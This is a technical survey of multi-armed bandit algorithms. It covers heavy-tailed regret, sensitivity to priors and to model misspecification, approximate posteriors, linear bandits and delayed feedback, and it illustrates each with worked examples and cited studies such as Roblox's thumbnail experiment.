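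Yan and Zhong call the extra regret mild because γ and β can grow extremely slowly, but slowly growing factors can still be large. In their simulations they set both to (1 + ln(ln T))², which is already about 10 at a horizon of 10,000. Across 5,000 simulations of six arms, three of them tied, this choice brought the coverage of ordinary 95% intervals close to 95%. Larger values hardly improved coverage and raised regret further. Ordinary Thompson sampling had the lowest regret throughout, though the difference was smaller than the theoretical limits suggest.

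These repairs don't get around Chen and Lu's limit. A rule can be stable in the long run for every fixed set of arms and still have very uneven counts at any horizon a real site will reach. If γ grows slowly, the split between tied arms evens out just as slowly.

### When an arbitrary favourite does harm

Users lose nothing when a rule settles on one of several equally good arms. If their outcomes are all that matter, a more even split would only add regret, and ordinary Thompson sampling may be preferable because it assigns fewer users to inferior arms. This holds as long as nobody later reads the favourite's large share as proof that it is better.

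Picking a favourite matters more when the arms are people. If a content platform treats creators as arms, two equally good creators competing for 10,000 views each get 5,000 on average. But each experiences only one run, and if all splits are equally likely, there is a one in five chance that one of them gets fewer than 1,000 views. Chen and Lu warn that creators may see such swings as unfair, leave the platform or put in less effort, which eventually makes the content worse for users too. For platforms that distribute tasks among workers, Kalvit and Zeevi argue that equally able workers should get similar amounts of work in almost every run, because equality on average doesn't help a worker who gets hardly any.

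## How often does a bad start cause a lasting loss?

A bad start seldom causes a lasting loss, but very large losses are more common than a rule's average regret suggests. For rules that reach the lowest possible average regret (Lai and Robbins's minimum), such as KL-UCB and Thompson sampling, the chance of losing more than x falls only about as fast as 1/x, so a loss ten times larger is only about ten times rarer. *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2021) proves this for nearly all continuous rewards. It also shows that these losses usually happen because the best arm does badly in its first few trials and the rule then hardly tries it again.

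### How an average hides large losses

Suppose a homework site compares two hints by the scores students get afterwards. The better hint adds 0.3 points more per student on average, and 10,000 students take part, so showing everyone the worse hint would lose 3,000 points. One rule for choosing hints loses 60 points in every run. Another loses 30 points in 99% of runs and all 3,000 in the other 1%. Both have an average regret of about 60 points.

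Someone who compared the two rules in 20 simulated runs would probably prefer the second. There is an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) that none of its runs goes badly, and its measured average regret would then be 30.

Real rules have a wider range of outcomes, but the problem is similar. If the chance of losing more than x is proportional to 1/x, losses between 300 and 3,000 add as much to the average as losses between 30 and 300, because they are ten times rarer and ten times larger.

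Most runs show no sign of this. If scores are normally distributed with a variance of 1, a formula from another paper by Fan and Glynn puts typical regret in this example at about 61, with a standard deviation of 29. A loss of 3,000 is about 100 standard deviations above that, so it would essentially never happen if regret followed a bell curve. But Fan and Glynn show that average squared regret grows almost in proportion to the horizon T. The standard deviation over all runs, including the rare bad ones, therefore eventually grows almost like √T, while the spread of typical runs grows only like √(ln T).

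### Why the best arm's first trials matter

Let A be the better hint, B the other, and g the gap between them. The argument compares the real hints with an imaginary case where A is worse.

1. If A were truly worse than B by D points, a rule that reaches Lai and Robbins's minimum would show A to only about 2 ln(T)/D² of the T students.
2. The real A can look that bad by chance. The probability that its first n students average D points below B's true average is about e^(−n(D+g)²/2).
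3. If this happens with the first 2 ln(T)/D² students, the rule has the same data as in the imaginary case. It therefore shows B to nearly everyone else.
4. Putting that number of students into the formula gives a probability of about T^(−(1+g/D)²).

With a gap of 0.3, the exponent is −4 if A's early average is 0.3 points below B's, and −1.7 if it is 1 point below. If it is 4.3 points below, the exponent is −1.14, and with 10,000 students a single result that bad is enough to cause a large loss. Such a loss is therefore more likely to come from one or two terrible results than from a long run of slightly disappointing ones. As the horizon grows, the first result can be even worse, and the exponent approaches −1.

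A rule's average loss limits how often it can have a large loss. If a rule loses 61 points on average, it can lose 1,500 or more in at most 61/1,500, or about 4%, of runs. The average grows only like ln(T), so the maximum chance of a loss proportional to T falls almost as fast as 1/T.

These results describe how fast the probability falls but leave out constant factors, which can matter at a real horizon. For a UCB rule with a bonus of √(2 ln(t)/n), a gap of 0.3 and 10,000 students, the probability that A is not chosen again before the end is about 1 in 100,000, summed over bad starts of every length. That is one tenth of 1/T.

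The rule could also go wrong by overestimating B, but this is much less likely. B keeps getting students, so its average would have to stay too high over thousands of results. Fan and Glynn prove that even in runs with a large loss, the inferior arm's observed average is almost always close to its true value. The misleading results are the few from the best arm.

With more than two arms, a rule that settles on the wrong arm usually settles on the second-best. It settles on the third-best only if both better arms start badly, and the chance of that falls like 1/x² instead of 1/x.

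### Which rewards have the heaviest tails

The 1/x result holds only if the best arm can look so bad that the gap between the arms hardly matters. Normal rewards allow this because they can be arbitrarily low. Rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1 also allow it, because an average very close to 0 would be almost as surprising from the worse arm as from the better one.

Yes-or-no rewards have lighter tails because the worst possible start is a run of failures, and the better arm fails less often. Suppose the hints solve the problem for 60% and 40% of students. After n failures and no successes, KL-UCB's score for the better hint is 1 − t^(−1/n), ignoring the small ln(ln(T)) term. KL-UCB returns to that hint when its score exceeds about 0.4, which takes roughly (1/0.6)^n students. The chance that the better hint starts with n failures is 0.4^n, so the chance of a wait longer than x students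 falls like x^(−1.8), since ln(0.4)/ln(0.6) is about 1.8. A loss ten times larger is then about 60 times rarer.

For the website with click rates of 10% and 8%, the exponent is only −1.26, so a loss ten times larger is about 18 times rarer. As the gap between two arms shrinks, the exponent approaches −1 for yes-or-no rewards as well. Fan and Glynn simulated KL-UCB with a worse arm at 40% and a better one at 47.5%, 50% or 52.5%. The tail exponents were close to the predicted −1.26, −1.36 and −1.46 over horizons of 3,400 to 10,000 participants.

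These results assume that the general shape of the reward distribution is known, for example that it is normal. Panda and Agrawal (2026) relax this assumption in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*. Their rule scores each arm by the highest mean among all the distributions that fit the arm's results closely enough. It can work with only a known range for the rewards, or a limit on how extreme they tend to be. They prove that the rule reaches the lowest possible average regret and that the tail of its regret distribution falls at least about as fast as 1/x.

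If rewards can take only a few known values, such as star ratings, Panda and Agrawal find the exact rate, which matches Fan and Glynn's lower limit. For other rewards within a known range, the upper and lower limits don't meet, so the tail may be lighter than 1/x. They prove these results only for a UCB rule and leave Thompson sampling for future work.

### When the rule underestimates the noise

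The results so far require the rule to use the correct reward variance. Suppose it assumes a variance of σ² when the best arm's true variance is σ₀². It still stops choosing the arm after about 2σ² ln(T)/D² bad results, but a noisier arm produces such results by chance more often. The tail exponent becomes −σ²/σ₀². If σ₀² is larger than σ², the exponent is between −1 and 0, and average regret grows at least nearly as fast as T^(1−σ²/σ₀²).

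The table shows what this means for normal rewards. The chances leave out constant factors, so only the differences between rows are informative.

| True variance divided by assumed variance | Chance of losing a large share of the possible reward, 10,000 participants | Growth of average regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | ln T |
| 1.5 | 1 in 460 | T^(1/3) |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | T^(1/2) |
| 4 | 1 in 10 | T^(3/4) |

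In the last row, multiplying the number of participants by 100 multiplies regret by about 32. With the correct variance, going from 10,000 participants to a million raises regret by only 50%. As the true variance increases further, average regret gets closer to growing in proportion to the number of participants. Fan and Glynn simulated a UCB rule with an assumed variance of 1, true variances from 1 to 4 and a gap of 0.1, and the tails approached the predicted rates. The same formula holds for Thompson sampling with normal rewards.

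A second set of simulations, in *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-tailed Risk* (Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, 2022), gave each of 500 simulated participants one of two arms, with true average rewards of 0.2 and 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1. The average total reward is 400 if everyone gets the better arm and 100 if everyone gets the worse one. In 5,000 runs, Thompson sampling earned 390 on average when it assumed a standard deviation of 0.8, but only 351 when it assumed 0.1. Many of the runs that assumed 0.1 ended near 100. If their average fell 49 short of 400 only because some runs were stuck on the worse arm from the start, about one run in six would have been stuck.

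This mistake does not arise with yes-or-no rewards, because the success rate determines the variance. The danger is greater with rewards such as revenue per visitor, where a few large purchases account for much of the variation and an early sample can easily miss them.

### When successive results are correlated

A rule with the right variance can also underestimate the risk of an unlucky run if consecutive results tend to be similar. For example, students from the same class might see a hint around the same time, so several weak students could arrive together. Ten such results carry less information than ten independent ones, but the rule gives them the same weight.

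Fan and Glynn study normal rewards in which each result carries over a fraction β of the previous result's distance from the arm's average. The tail exponent of regret is then at least −(1−β)/(1+β), so the tail is at least that heavy. The average of a long series of such results has (1+β)/(1−β) times the variance it would have if they were independent, so the effect is the same as underestimating the variance by that factor. When β is 0.5, the factor is 3 and average regret grows nearly as fast as T^(2/3) or faster. When β is 0.9, it grows nearly as fast as T^0.95 or faster.

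They also calculated exponents for yes-or-no rewards. In every case in the table, the best arm succeeds 80% of the time overall, but its chance of success depends on whether it succeeded for the previous participant who got it. The rule is KL-UCB, which treats results as independent.

| Success rate after a failure | Success rate after a success | Tail exponent, gap of 10 points | Tail exponent, gap of 4 points |
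|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | −1.34 | −1.13 |
| 70% | 82.5% | −1.00 | −0.84 |
| 60% | 85% | −0.76 | −0.64 |
| 50% | 87.5% | −0.58 | −0.49 |

Even the mild correlation in the second row removes the protection that yes-or-no rewards normally give. In the last row, with a gap of 10 points, average regret grows nearly as fast as T^0.42, or faster.

The calculations assume that an arm's sequence advances only when the rule picks that arm. So they apply when each participant resembles the previous person on the same arm, but not when the audience changes with the time of day.

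### Exploring more, and what it costs

Fan and Glynn's remedy is to explore (1+b) times as much, where b is a positive number that the designer chooses. In KL-UCB, this means dividing the Kullback–Leibler divergence by 1+b, which widens the range of true rates treated as plausible for each arm. For normal rewards, this is the same as multiplying the assumed variance by 1+b. The chance of a loss above x then falls at least as fast as x^(−(1+b)).

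The drawback is that an inferior arm gets 1+b times as many participants in the long run. Fan and Glynn prove that this increase is the smallest possible, because any rule with a tail this light on every problem of a given type must explore at least that much.

In the example with a gap of 0.3 and 10,000 students, setting b to 1 raises the number of students who get the worse hint from about 205 to 410, and average regret from 61 to 123. With b at 1, a loss ten times larger is 100 times rarer, instead of only ten times rarer. Average regret also still grows only like ln(T) as long as the true variance is at most twice the assumed one.

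For correlated results, the designer needs a larger b. With the carry-over fraction β at 0.5, the rule must explore more than three times as much to bring the exponent below −1. Fan and Glynn ran simulations with β up to 0.45 and 10,000 participants, exploring 1.1 times as much as the formula requires. The tails fell slightly faster than x^(−1.1), as intended. Fan and Glynn have proved that the method works for some sequences with a limited number of values, like those in the table, but they have no proof for the normally distributed sequences they simulated.

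UCB1 already has this protection. Its bonus suits rewards with a variance of 1, but rewards between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 1/4. By Fan and Glynn's formula, this is like exploring at least four times as much as necessary, and the tail falls at least as fast as x^(−4). UCB1's high average regret in earlier examples therefore comes with a lower risk of large losses. Halder and colleagues proposed widening the posterior in Thompson sampling to make arm counts more predictable, and this should also make large losses rarer.

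### Giving up more of the average

Exploring (1+b) times as much makes the chance of a loss larger than x fall faster as x grows, but still only as a power of x. Simchi-Levi and colleagues proved in 2022 that no rule can do much better while keeping its average regret on the order of ln(T) on every problem, where T is the horizon. A rule must incur more regret on easy problems if its chance of losing a fixed share of the possible reward is to fall exponentially with some power of T.

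Their own rule does this with a bonus proportional to √(T ln(T))/n. This is √(T/n) times the usual bonus, so it is very large when an arm has few trials, and it shrinks faster as results come in. With two arms, the rule alternates between them for roughly the first √T participants whatever the results, so a few bad early results can't make it drop the best arm. Its worst-case average regret grows like √(T ln(T)), as UCB1's does. The chance of losing a fixed share of the possible reward falls like e^(−c√T) for some constant c, and no rule with worst-case average regret near √T can make that chance fall at a faster rate.

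When the gap is large, this bonus gives the worse arm to many more participants than the usual bonus does. If the constant in the bonus is 1 and the gap is 0.3, the worse arm gets about 1,000 of 10,000 participants instead of 205. With a million participants, it gets about 12,400 instead of 307.

In the simulation with 500 participants, however, the new UCB rule earned 393 on average with a constant of 0.1, slightly more than the best result for Thompson sampling or ordinary UCB, and almost no run ended with a very low reward. A version that doesn't require the horizon in advance earned 392 with a constant of 0.1 and 360 with 0.8. Setting the constant too high assigns more participants than necessary to the worse arm in every run, while setting the ordinary rules' noise too low leaves some runs stuck on that arm.

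*Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, 2023) works out the intermediate tradeoffs between average regret and the chance of a large loss. If a designer accepts average regret that grows like T^β on any given problem, where T is the number of participants and β is between 0 and 1, the chance of a large loss can fall about as fast as e^(−T^β), ignoring constants and logarithms. With 10,000 participants, T^β is 10 if β is 1/4 and 100 if β is 1/2.

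This only works if the designer knows the horizon in advance. Otherwise, the probability of a loss of x can fall no faster than about e^(−x^β), which is slower because x is smaller than T. A rule designed without a known horizon has to keep regret low from the start, so it explores less early on, and a loss of x can happen as soon as there have been enough participants to accumulate it. An operator who can fix the length of an experiment beforehand can therefore get more protection for the same average regret.

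### One large experiment or thousands of small ones

Simchi-Levi and colleagues compare judging a rule by its average regret alone to choosing investments by expected return alone. How much the variation around that average matters depends on how many times the operator runs the rule.

An operator with thousands of similar experiments can mostly rely on average regret. Suppose 1,000 homework sites each use the second rule from the start of this section, which loses 3,000 points in 1% of runs. On average, about ten sites get stuck and the total regret is about 60,000 points, with a standard deviation of roughly 16% of that total. The operator can predict this regret and compare it with that of another rule. With enough experiments, the operator can also split users evenly between the options in a random sample of them, and use the results to estimate how often the others got stuck.

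An operator with one large experiment doesn't have these advantages. The run either goes well or loses up to 3,000 points, and the operator can't tell which happened from the log if the best arm has only a few results. Panda and Agrawal give clinical trials as the main example, because a large regret there means that many patients got an inferior treatment.

If the assumptions about noise are correct, a longer experiment is less likely to lose a large share of the possible reward. The chance falls like 1/T, where T is the number of users, while the amount at stake grows like T. These effects roughly cancel, so such failures add about the same amount to average regret however long the experiment runs. A trial with 300 patients is more likely to get stuck on a worse option than a site with 10,000 visitors, but it has fewer people to harm.

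Extra exploration is easiest to justify when the operator doesn't know how noisy rewards are. In the example with a gap of 0.3, suppose the true variance is four times the assumed one. Ignoring constants, there is a 1 in 10 chance of losing about 3,000 points, which adds 300 to average regret. Exploring twice as much lowers that chance to 1 in 100 and the added regret to 30, though the extra exploration itself adds about 60. Both kinds of operator gain, because average regret and the chance of a large loss both fall.

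If the assumed noise is right, the same extra exploration still loses about 60 points per run, but it protects against a loss that had only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening. That isn't worthwhile for an operator running thousands of experiments. For a single experiment, it makes sense only if a large loss would do damage far out of proportion to the points lost.

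## What happens when the model, the prior or the timing of feedback is wrong?

A wrong assumption can make a bandit algorithm neglect the best arm for much longer than bad luck alone would. The previous section described how this happens when the noise is underestimated. Thompson sampling can also go wrong when its prior is confident but mistaken, when none of its candidate models is true, or when its posterior can only be approximated. UCB1 avoids these problems because it has no prior or posterior. But both Thompson sampling and UCB methods can explore too little when one model covers all the arms or when results arrive late.

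### Confident priors

Suppose a homework site knows that its existing hint works for 40% of students, and it adds a new hint with a true success rate of 60%. Under Thompson sampling, the next student gets the new hint if the success rate drawn for it is above 0.4. The table shows how often that happens at first under three priors, and how many students arrive on average before the new hint has ten results.

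| Prior for the new hint | Mean of the prior | Chance of getting the first student | Students before ten results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | 50% | 60% | 17 |
| Beta(1,9) | 10% | 1 in 100 | 440 |
| Beta(2,18) | 10% | 1 in 1,200 | 5,000 |

A flat prior would become Beta(2,18) after 1 success in 18 trials. A mistaken prior equivalent to data from only 18 students therefore delays the new hint by thousands of students and leads to about 1,000 fewer correct answers.

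Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, worked out how regret depends on the prior in a simple case. A site considers two possible models. In both, the old hint works for half of students. The new hint works slightly more often than the old one in the first model and slightly less often in the second. If the first model is true and the prior gives it probability p, worst-case regret over T participants grows like √(T/p). Lowering p from 1/2 to 1/200 multiplies worst-case regret by ten.

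A rough calculation shows where the formula comes from. Thompson sampling tries the new hint with probability p. If the hint's advantage is Δ, detecting it takes about 1/Δ² results from the new hint, and so about 1/(pΔ²) students. Each of them loses about Δ, so the total loss is about 1/(pΔ). The loss also can't exceed ΔT, which is the loss from never using the new hint. These two limits are equal when Δ is 1/√(pT), and the loss is then √(T/p).

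This calculation assumes that the waits between trials don't get shorter as evidence accumulates. Liu and Li prove something close to this, that the average over all runs of 1 divided by the posterior probability of the true model stays constant. In most runs that probability becomes high, but in a few it falls so low that the waits become extremely long.

If the prior gives the true model a probability p close to 1, regret grows only like √((1−p)T), compared with √(T/p) when p is small. With 10,000 participants, and ignoring constants, these terms are 10 for p = 0.99 and 1,000 for p = 0.01. Liu and Li conclude that Thompson sampling may explore too little in general. They suggest adding exploration that doesn't depend on the prior, but leave open whether Thompson sampling would then still benefit from a good prior.

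With unlimited participants, any prior that gives the truth some probability eventually stops mattering. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, point out that this doesn't help a news site that can show a new reader only a few articles before the reader leaves. For rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that a wrong prior lowers the total reward over H participants by at most 2H²ε, where ε is the largest difference between the probabilities that the wrong prior and the right one give to any event. If ε is 1%, the loss over ten participants is at most 2. At the same ε, the limit exceeds the total possible reward beyond 50 participants, so it is not useful for longer experiments.

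The news site can correct its prior because it faces the same problem with every reader. It can explore with the first readers, estimate from their responses how article appeal varies, and use that estimate as the prior for later readers. In simulations by Simchowitz and colleagues, estimating the prior's spread as well as its average helped.

For any horizon, a bad enough prior can keep Thompson sampling from ever trying a good arm. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) describes a choice between safe arms that succeed half the time and risky arms that might succeed 75% of the time. The prior gives each risky arm a probability of only 1/T² of being that good, where T is the number of participants. With 10,000 participants, that is 1 in 100 million, and Thompson sampling has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever trying a particular risky arm. If one of them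 is good, Thompson sampling loses about 2,500 successes compared with always choosing that arm.

### Priors meant to be neutral

Even a prior meant to be neutral can increase regret. *Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Gaussian Bandits Depends on Priors* (Honda and Takemura, 2013) analyzes normally distributed rewards with unknown means and variances. It proves that Thompson sampling achieves the lowest possible long-run regret if the prior treats all variances as equally likely. Under the Jeffreys prior, a standard neutral choice, expected regret grows as a power of the horizon instead of its logarithm.

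The difference comes from the first few results. The Jeffreys prior gives more weight to small variances and lets the rule start after two trials per arm. If the better arm's first two results happen to be low and nearly identical, the rule treats that arm as reliably bad.

Suppose test scores have a variance of 1, the better hint's average is 0.3 points higher, and the site knows the other hint's average exactly. Under the Jeffreys prior, in about 1 run in 280, the better hint's first two results are so low and close together that its chance of being shown to the next student falls below 1 in 10,000. The prior that treats all variances equally needs four trials per arm before it gives a usable posterior, and four results are much less likely to agree by accident. Honda and Takemura note that the Jeffreys prior does well in most runs, but that rare, enormous losses raise its average loss.

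### Roblox's prior for new thumbnails

Roblox had the opposite problem, because its prior overrated new thumbnails. Zhao explains that a Beta(1,1) prior treats a new thumbnail as if it had a 50% success rate, when real rates are far lower. A new thumbnail's draw beats a leader with a 9% success rate 91% of the time. Roblox's data also reached the system 3–7 hours late, so a poor thumbnail could get most of the traffic for hours.

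Roblox now calculates a new thumbnail's prior from the leader's record. The designer chooses the probability that the new thumbnail's first draw beats the leader's, and how much weight the prior gets relative to the leader's data. If the leader has a 9% success rate over 10,000 views, the target probability is 10% and the weight is one tenth, the new thumbnail starts as if it had already had 1,000 views and succeeded in about 7.7% of them.

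Zhao simulated five thumbnails with success rates of 5% to 9%, and added a sixth with a rate of 1% partway through. With updates every 10,000 views, the best version of the new, lower prior earned 8,798 successes over ten batches, compared with 8,034 for the flat prior. Most of this difference comes from the first batch after the sixth thumbnail was added, when the flat prior would give it about 9,100 views, each 8 percentage points less likely to succeed than a view of the best thumbnail. But the simulation can't show whether the lower prior delays good new thumbnails, because the one Zhao added was deliberately weak.

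The live test ran for 20 days, with games assigned at random to three groups. Success meant that a player started the game from the thumbnail and played longer than a set time.

| Group | Change in success rate | Views that went to thumbnails other than the eventual winner |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | – | 64.1% |
| New prior, 3% target | +0.20% (p = 0.034) | 52.1% |
| New prior, 10% target | +0.19% (p = 0.016) | 50.6% |

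Whenever a developer added a thumbnail, the old system also deleted the data on all the existing ones, so we can't tell from the test how much of the benefit came from the new prior and how much from keeping old data. New thumbnails won about 72% of the time with either target, which suggests that the 3% target didn't hold good ones back more than the 10% target did. Roblox launched the 10% version, partly because developers could barely see a 3% share on their dashboards and felt the system was neglecting their new thumbnails.

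### Models that leave out the truth

Thompson sampling can settle permanently on one option when the true model isn't among those it considers. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) applies this to a seller learning how price affects sales. Suppose a shop charges either $4 or $6 and believes that each extra dollar reduces sales by one a day, when the true reduction is half a sale. The shop considers two models, one with high demand and one with low.

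| Price | Daily sales, high-demand model | Daily sales, low-demand model | True daily sales | True daily revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 8 | 4 | 5.5 | $22 |
| $6 | 6 | 2 | 4.5 | $27 |

The high-demand model recommends $6, and the low-demand model recommends $4. If early luck favours the low-demand model, the shop charges $4 and sells about 5.5 items a day. That is closer to the low-demand model's prediction of 4 than to the high-demand model's 8, so the sales support the low-demand model even though its price is wrong. If daily sales have a variance of 1, each day at $4 typically divides the odds of the high-demand model by about 7. The daily chance of trying $6 again then shrinks so fast that its sum over all future days is finite, so the shop may never return to $6 and may lose $5 a day forever.

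Dai and colleagues prove that in this situation Thompson sampling always settles on one of the two models, and that the prior and early luck decide which. It can settle on a wrong model if, at the price that model recommends, the model is closer to the truth than its rival. This is a weaker condition than for the greedy rule discussed earlier, where a decoy model had to predict its own arm's reward exactly.

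The shop may also never settle on a price. If each extra dollar really reduces sales by 1.5, from 6.5 at $4 to 3.5 at $6, the results at each price favour the model that recommends the other price. Thompson sampling then switches between the two prices indefinitely, and the shop earns less on the days it charges $6, which is now the worse price.

Treating the two prices as separate arms would remove both problems, because Thompson sampling would then estimate each price's average from its own results. But the shop would no longer learn anything about one price from results at the other, which matters if it has many prices to test.

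### Approximate posteriors

A Beta posterior needs only two counts per arm. A neural network that predicts rewards may have millions of weights, and its exact posterior would assign a probability to every combination of their values. No practical formula exists for this posterior, so systems approximate it. Some fit a simpler distribution (variational inference), some run a random search that visits combinations of weights in proportion to their probability (Markov chain Monte Carlo), and some train several versions of the model and pick one at random for each participant (ensemble sampling).

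*Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke, 2019) shows how approximating the posterior can go wrong. In its example, arm 1 has a true average of 0.6 and arm 2 has 0.5, but the prior expects 0.1 and 0.9, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. Exact Thompson sampling soon learns that arm 2's average is about 0.5, and then still picks arm 1 about 21% of the time. If an approximation shrinks the posterior's standard deviation to 30% of its correct value, that chance falls to 0.4%. About two runs in three would then assign none of 100 participants to arm 1.

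In 1,000 simulated runs of 100 participants each, the narrow approximation mostly picked arm 2 and had higher regret than the exact rule. An approximation 4.5 times too wide also had higher regret, because it kept testing the worse arm.

Much smaller errors can cause regret that never levels off. Suppose the posterior gives arm 2 a 99% chance of being better, but arm 1 is actually better. If Thompson sampling draws from an approximation that ignores the remaining 1%, it always picks arm 2. The approximation's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the posterior, a common measure of such errors, is only 0.01. Phan and colleagues use a prior under which results from arm 2 give no information about which arm is better, so the posterior stays at 99% and the algorithm never tries arm 1. With separate priors for each arm, arm 2's results would at least show whether its average was lower than expected.

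Measuring the divergence in the other direction prevents this mistake but allows the opposite one. With an error of 0.01, an approximation can still give the worse arm to 1% of participants, however strong the evidence against it. If the arms' average rewards differ by 0.1, this loses only about one reward per 1,000 participants, but the loss continues for as long as the rule runs.

Adding random trials repairs approximations that explore too little. Phan and colleagues prove that picking a random arm with a probability such as 1/t for participant t is enough to make the exact posterior eventually concentrate on the best arm, and that an approximation that stays close to it must then do the same. In a simulation with 50 arms and 3,000 participants, random trials lowered the regret of ensemble sampling and variational inference. They didn't help the approximation that was too wide, because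 it was already exploring too much.

Later work found conditions under which approximate rules keep their guarantees without random trials. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2024), in *Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits*, describe earlier studies in which a Markov chain method, whose error shrinks as data accumulates, reached the best possible growth rate of regret. Their own result allows the error to stay constant, as it often does with variational inference. If the error is bounded in two divergences, linear Thompson sampling keeps its usual growth rate of regret with a larger constant. A bound on only one isn't enough. A company can't easily check these conditions because it doesn't have the exact posterior to compare with.

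For neural networks, the evidence comes mainly from simulations. *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations* (2026) tested a small network on a problem where high rewards are rare, with 16,000 participants and 25 repetitions. Sub-network approximations that kept more of the posterior's information had substantially lower regret than earlier sub-network approximations. A version with no measure of uncertainty did poorly.

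### When arms share parameters

Many systems use one model for all arms, so a result from one arm changes the predictions for the others. This speeds up learning, but it can also make a poor arm the best source of information, and neither UCB nor Thompson sampling selects an arm for the information it would provide.

*The End of Optimism?* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2016) gives an example with three arms. Suppose an email's reward is the sum of a picture's effect and a discount's effect, each multiplied by how much of it the email contains. The picture's true effect is 1 and the discount's is 0.

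| Email | Amount of picture | Amount of discount | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Discount only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mixed | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.99 |

The mixed email would be the best if the discount were worth more than 0.5. Sending the discount-only email is a quick way to test whether it is. For rewards with a variance of 1, the test takes about 8 ln(T) trials, each of which loses one point. Comparing the mixed email directly with the picture-only email takes about 20,000 ln(T) trials and loses 0.01 points each time, for a total loss of about 200 ln(T). UCB and Thompson sampling stop sending the discount-only email once it clearly isn't the best, so they learn mostly from the slow comparison.

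With 100 million participants, the quick method loses about 150 points and the slow method about 3,700. With 10,000 participants, the problem hardly matters, because sending everyone the mixed email would lose only 100 points.

Lattimore and Szepesvári prove that no rule based on optimism or Thompson sampling can reach the lowest possible long-run regret in linear problems like this, and that the gap can be arbitrarily large. Rules that account for how much information each arm would provide do better. In simulations with the same three arms, *Indexed Minimum Empirical Divergence-Based Algorithms for Linear Bandits* (2024) found that two kinds of these rules had much lower regret than linear versions of UCB and Thompson sampling.

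Linear Thompson sampling has a further weakness when arms have many features. It draws a random value around the estimate of each feature's effect. When an arm combines many features, these random deviations mostly cancel, but the errors in the estimates don't if they happen to line up with the arm.

*On Worst-case Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling* (Hamidi and Bayati, 2020) constructs a case in which the algorithm almost never picks the better arm. With 100 features, each tried once, that arm can be worth 5 points more than the alternative while the algorithm estimates it at 5 points less. The standard deviation of the algorithm's draws for the arm is only about 1.1, so it picks the arm about once in 260,000 participants. If choosing the alternative provides no new information, the chance stays that low. The wait for the better arm to be picked grows exponentially with the number of features.

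Only someone who already knew the rule's errors could design that arm. But Hamidi and Bayati also give examples with arms chosen in advance, where the cause is a wrong assumption about the prior or the noise. Even noise that is lower than the rule assumes can be enough. Suppose results contain no noise, but the rule assumes a noise variance of 1. It then estimates a feature's effect at half of the first result, and at two-thirds of it after a second trial gives the same result. The second trial tends to go to the feature that looks better, so the rule raises its high estimates more often than it corrects its low ones.

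The resulting bias is only about 0.05 points for each pair of features, but an arm that combines 10,000 pairs can accumulate a bias of about 5 points, enough to keep the system from showing it. So this mistake matters mainly for models with thousands of features.

The known fix is to widen the posterior, as in the steadier versions of Thompson sampling described earlier. Multiplying its variance by roughly the number of features, d, restores a regret bound for any linear problem, but that bound is √d times the regret of the best possible rule, or ten times with 100 features. Hamidi and Bayati prove that this much widening is unavoidable in general. If the best arms vary enough from one participant to another, a slightly modified rule needs far less widening.

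*Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling* (2026) shows that the widened rule is equivalent to using a tempered posterior, which counts each result as only a fraction of an observation. A linear UCB rule doesn't need the widening. Huang and colleagues also prove that a linear version of Bayes-UCB, the percentile rule described earlier, removes the extra factor of √d.

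### Batches and delayed results

A rule can't correct its mistakes between updates. In the earlier example, hint A has 3 successes in 5 trials and hint B has 1 in 5. If the site assigns the next 1,000 students before updating, Thompson sampling gives B to about 121 of them (4/33) and UCB1 gives it to none.

Suppose the early results were misleading, and the true success rates are 40% for A and 60% for B. In the first batch, Thompson sampling gives A to 879 students, which produces about 176 fewer correct answers than giving everyone B. The other 121 results are enough to show that B is better, so nearly all of the next batch gets B. UCB1 gives A to the entire first batch, which produces 200 fewer correct answers and no new results for B. It then gives B to the entire second batch, because B's score is 1.86 and A's is about 0.52.

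UCB1 makes the same switch even if the early results were accurate, so it explores too little in one batch and too much in the next. With true rates of 60% and 20%, it loses no correct answers in the first batch but 400 in the second, when all 1,000 students get the worse hint. Thompson sampling loses about 48 in the first batch and very few afterwards.

Thompson sampling's random assignment keeps both arms in use only while there is substantial doubt about which is better. With ten times as much data at the same success rates, its chance of picking B was about 1 in 50,000, so a batch of 1,000 would almost certainly leave B out. Long delays also raised Thompson sampling's regret in Chapelle and Li's simulation, though by less than they raised UCB's.

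Delays do more harm when they differ between arms. Suppose message A leads 10% of visitors to buy the same day, while message B leads 12% to buy three days later. If the site counts every visitor who hasn't bought yet as a failure, B has no successes in its first three days, and Thompson sampling nearly stops showing it. When the late purchases arrive and the site corrects its records, B recovers, but by then the site has shown the worse message to almost everyone for days. The site could avoid this by waiting three days before counting any visitor's result, but it would learn more slowly about both.

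*Optimization-Driven Adaptive Experimentation* (Che, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tested bandit rules that update only a few times, using 241 settings built from 78 experiments at the fashion retailer ASOS, with 750 simulated experiments in each setting. In the main comparison, each experiment had ten batches of 100 participants, and the rules were judged by how close the arm chosen at the end came to the best one. A version of Thompson sampling designed for finding the best arm beat an equal split of participants in only 51.8% of settings. When rules based on Thompson sampling did worse than the equal split, they did 10.7% worse on average.

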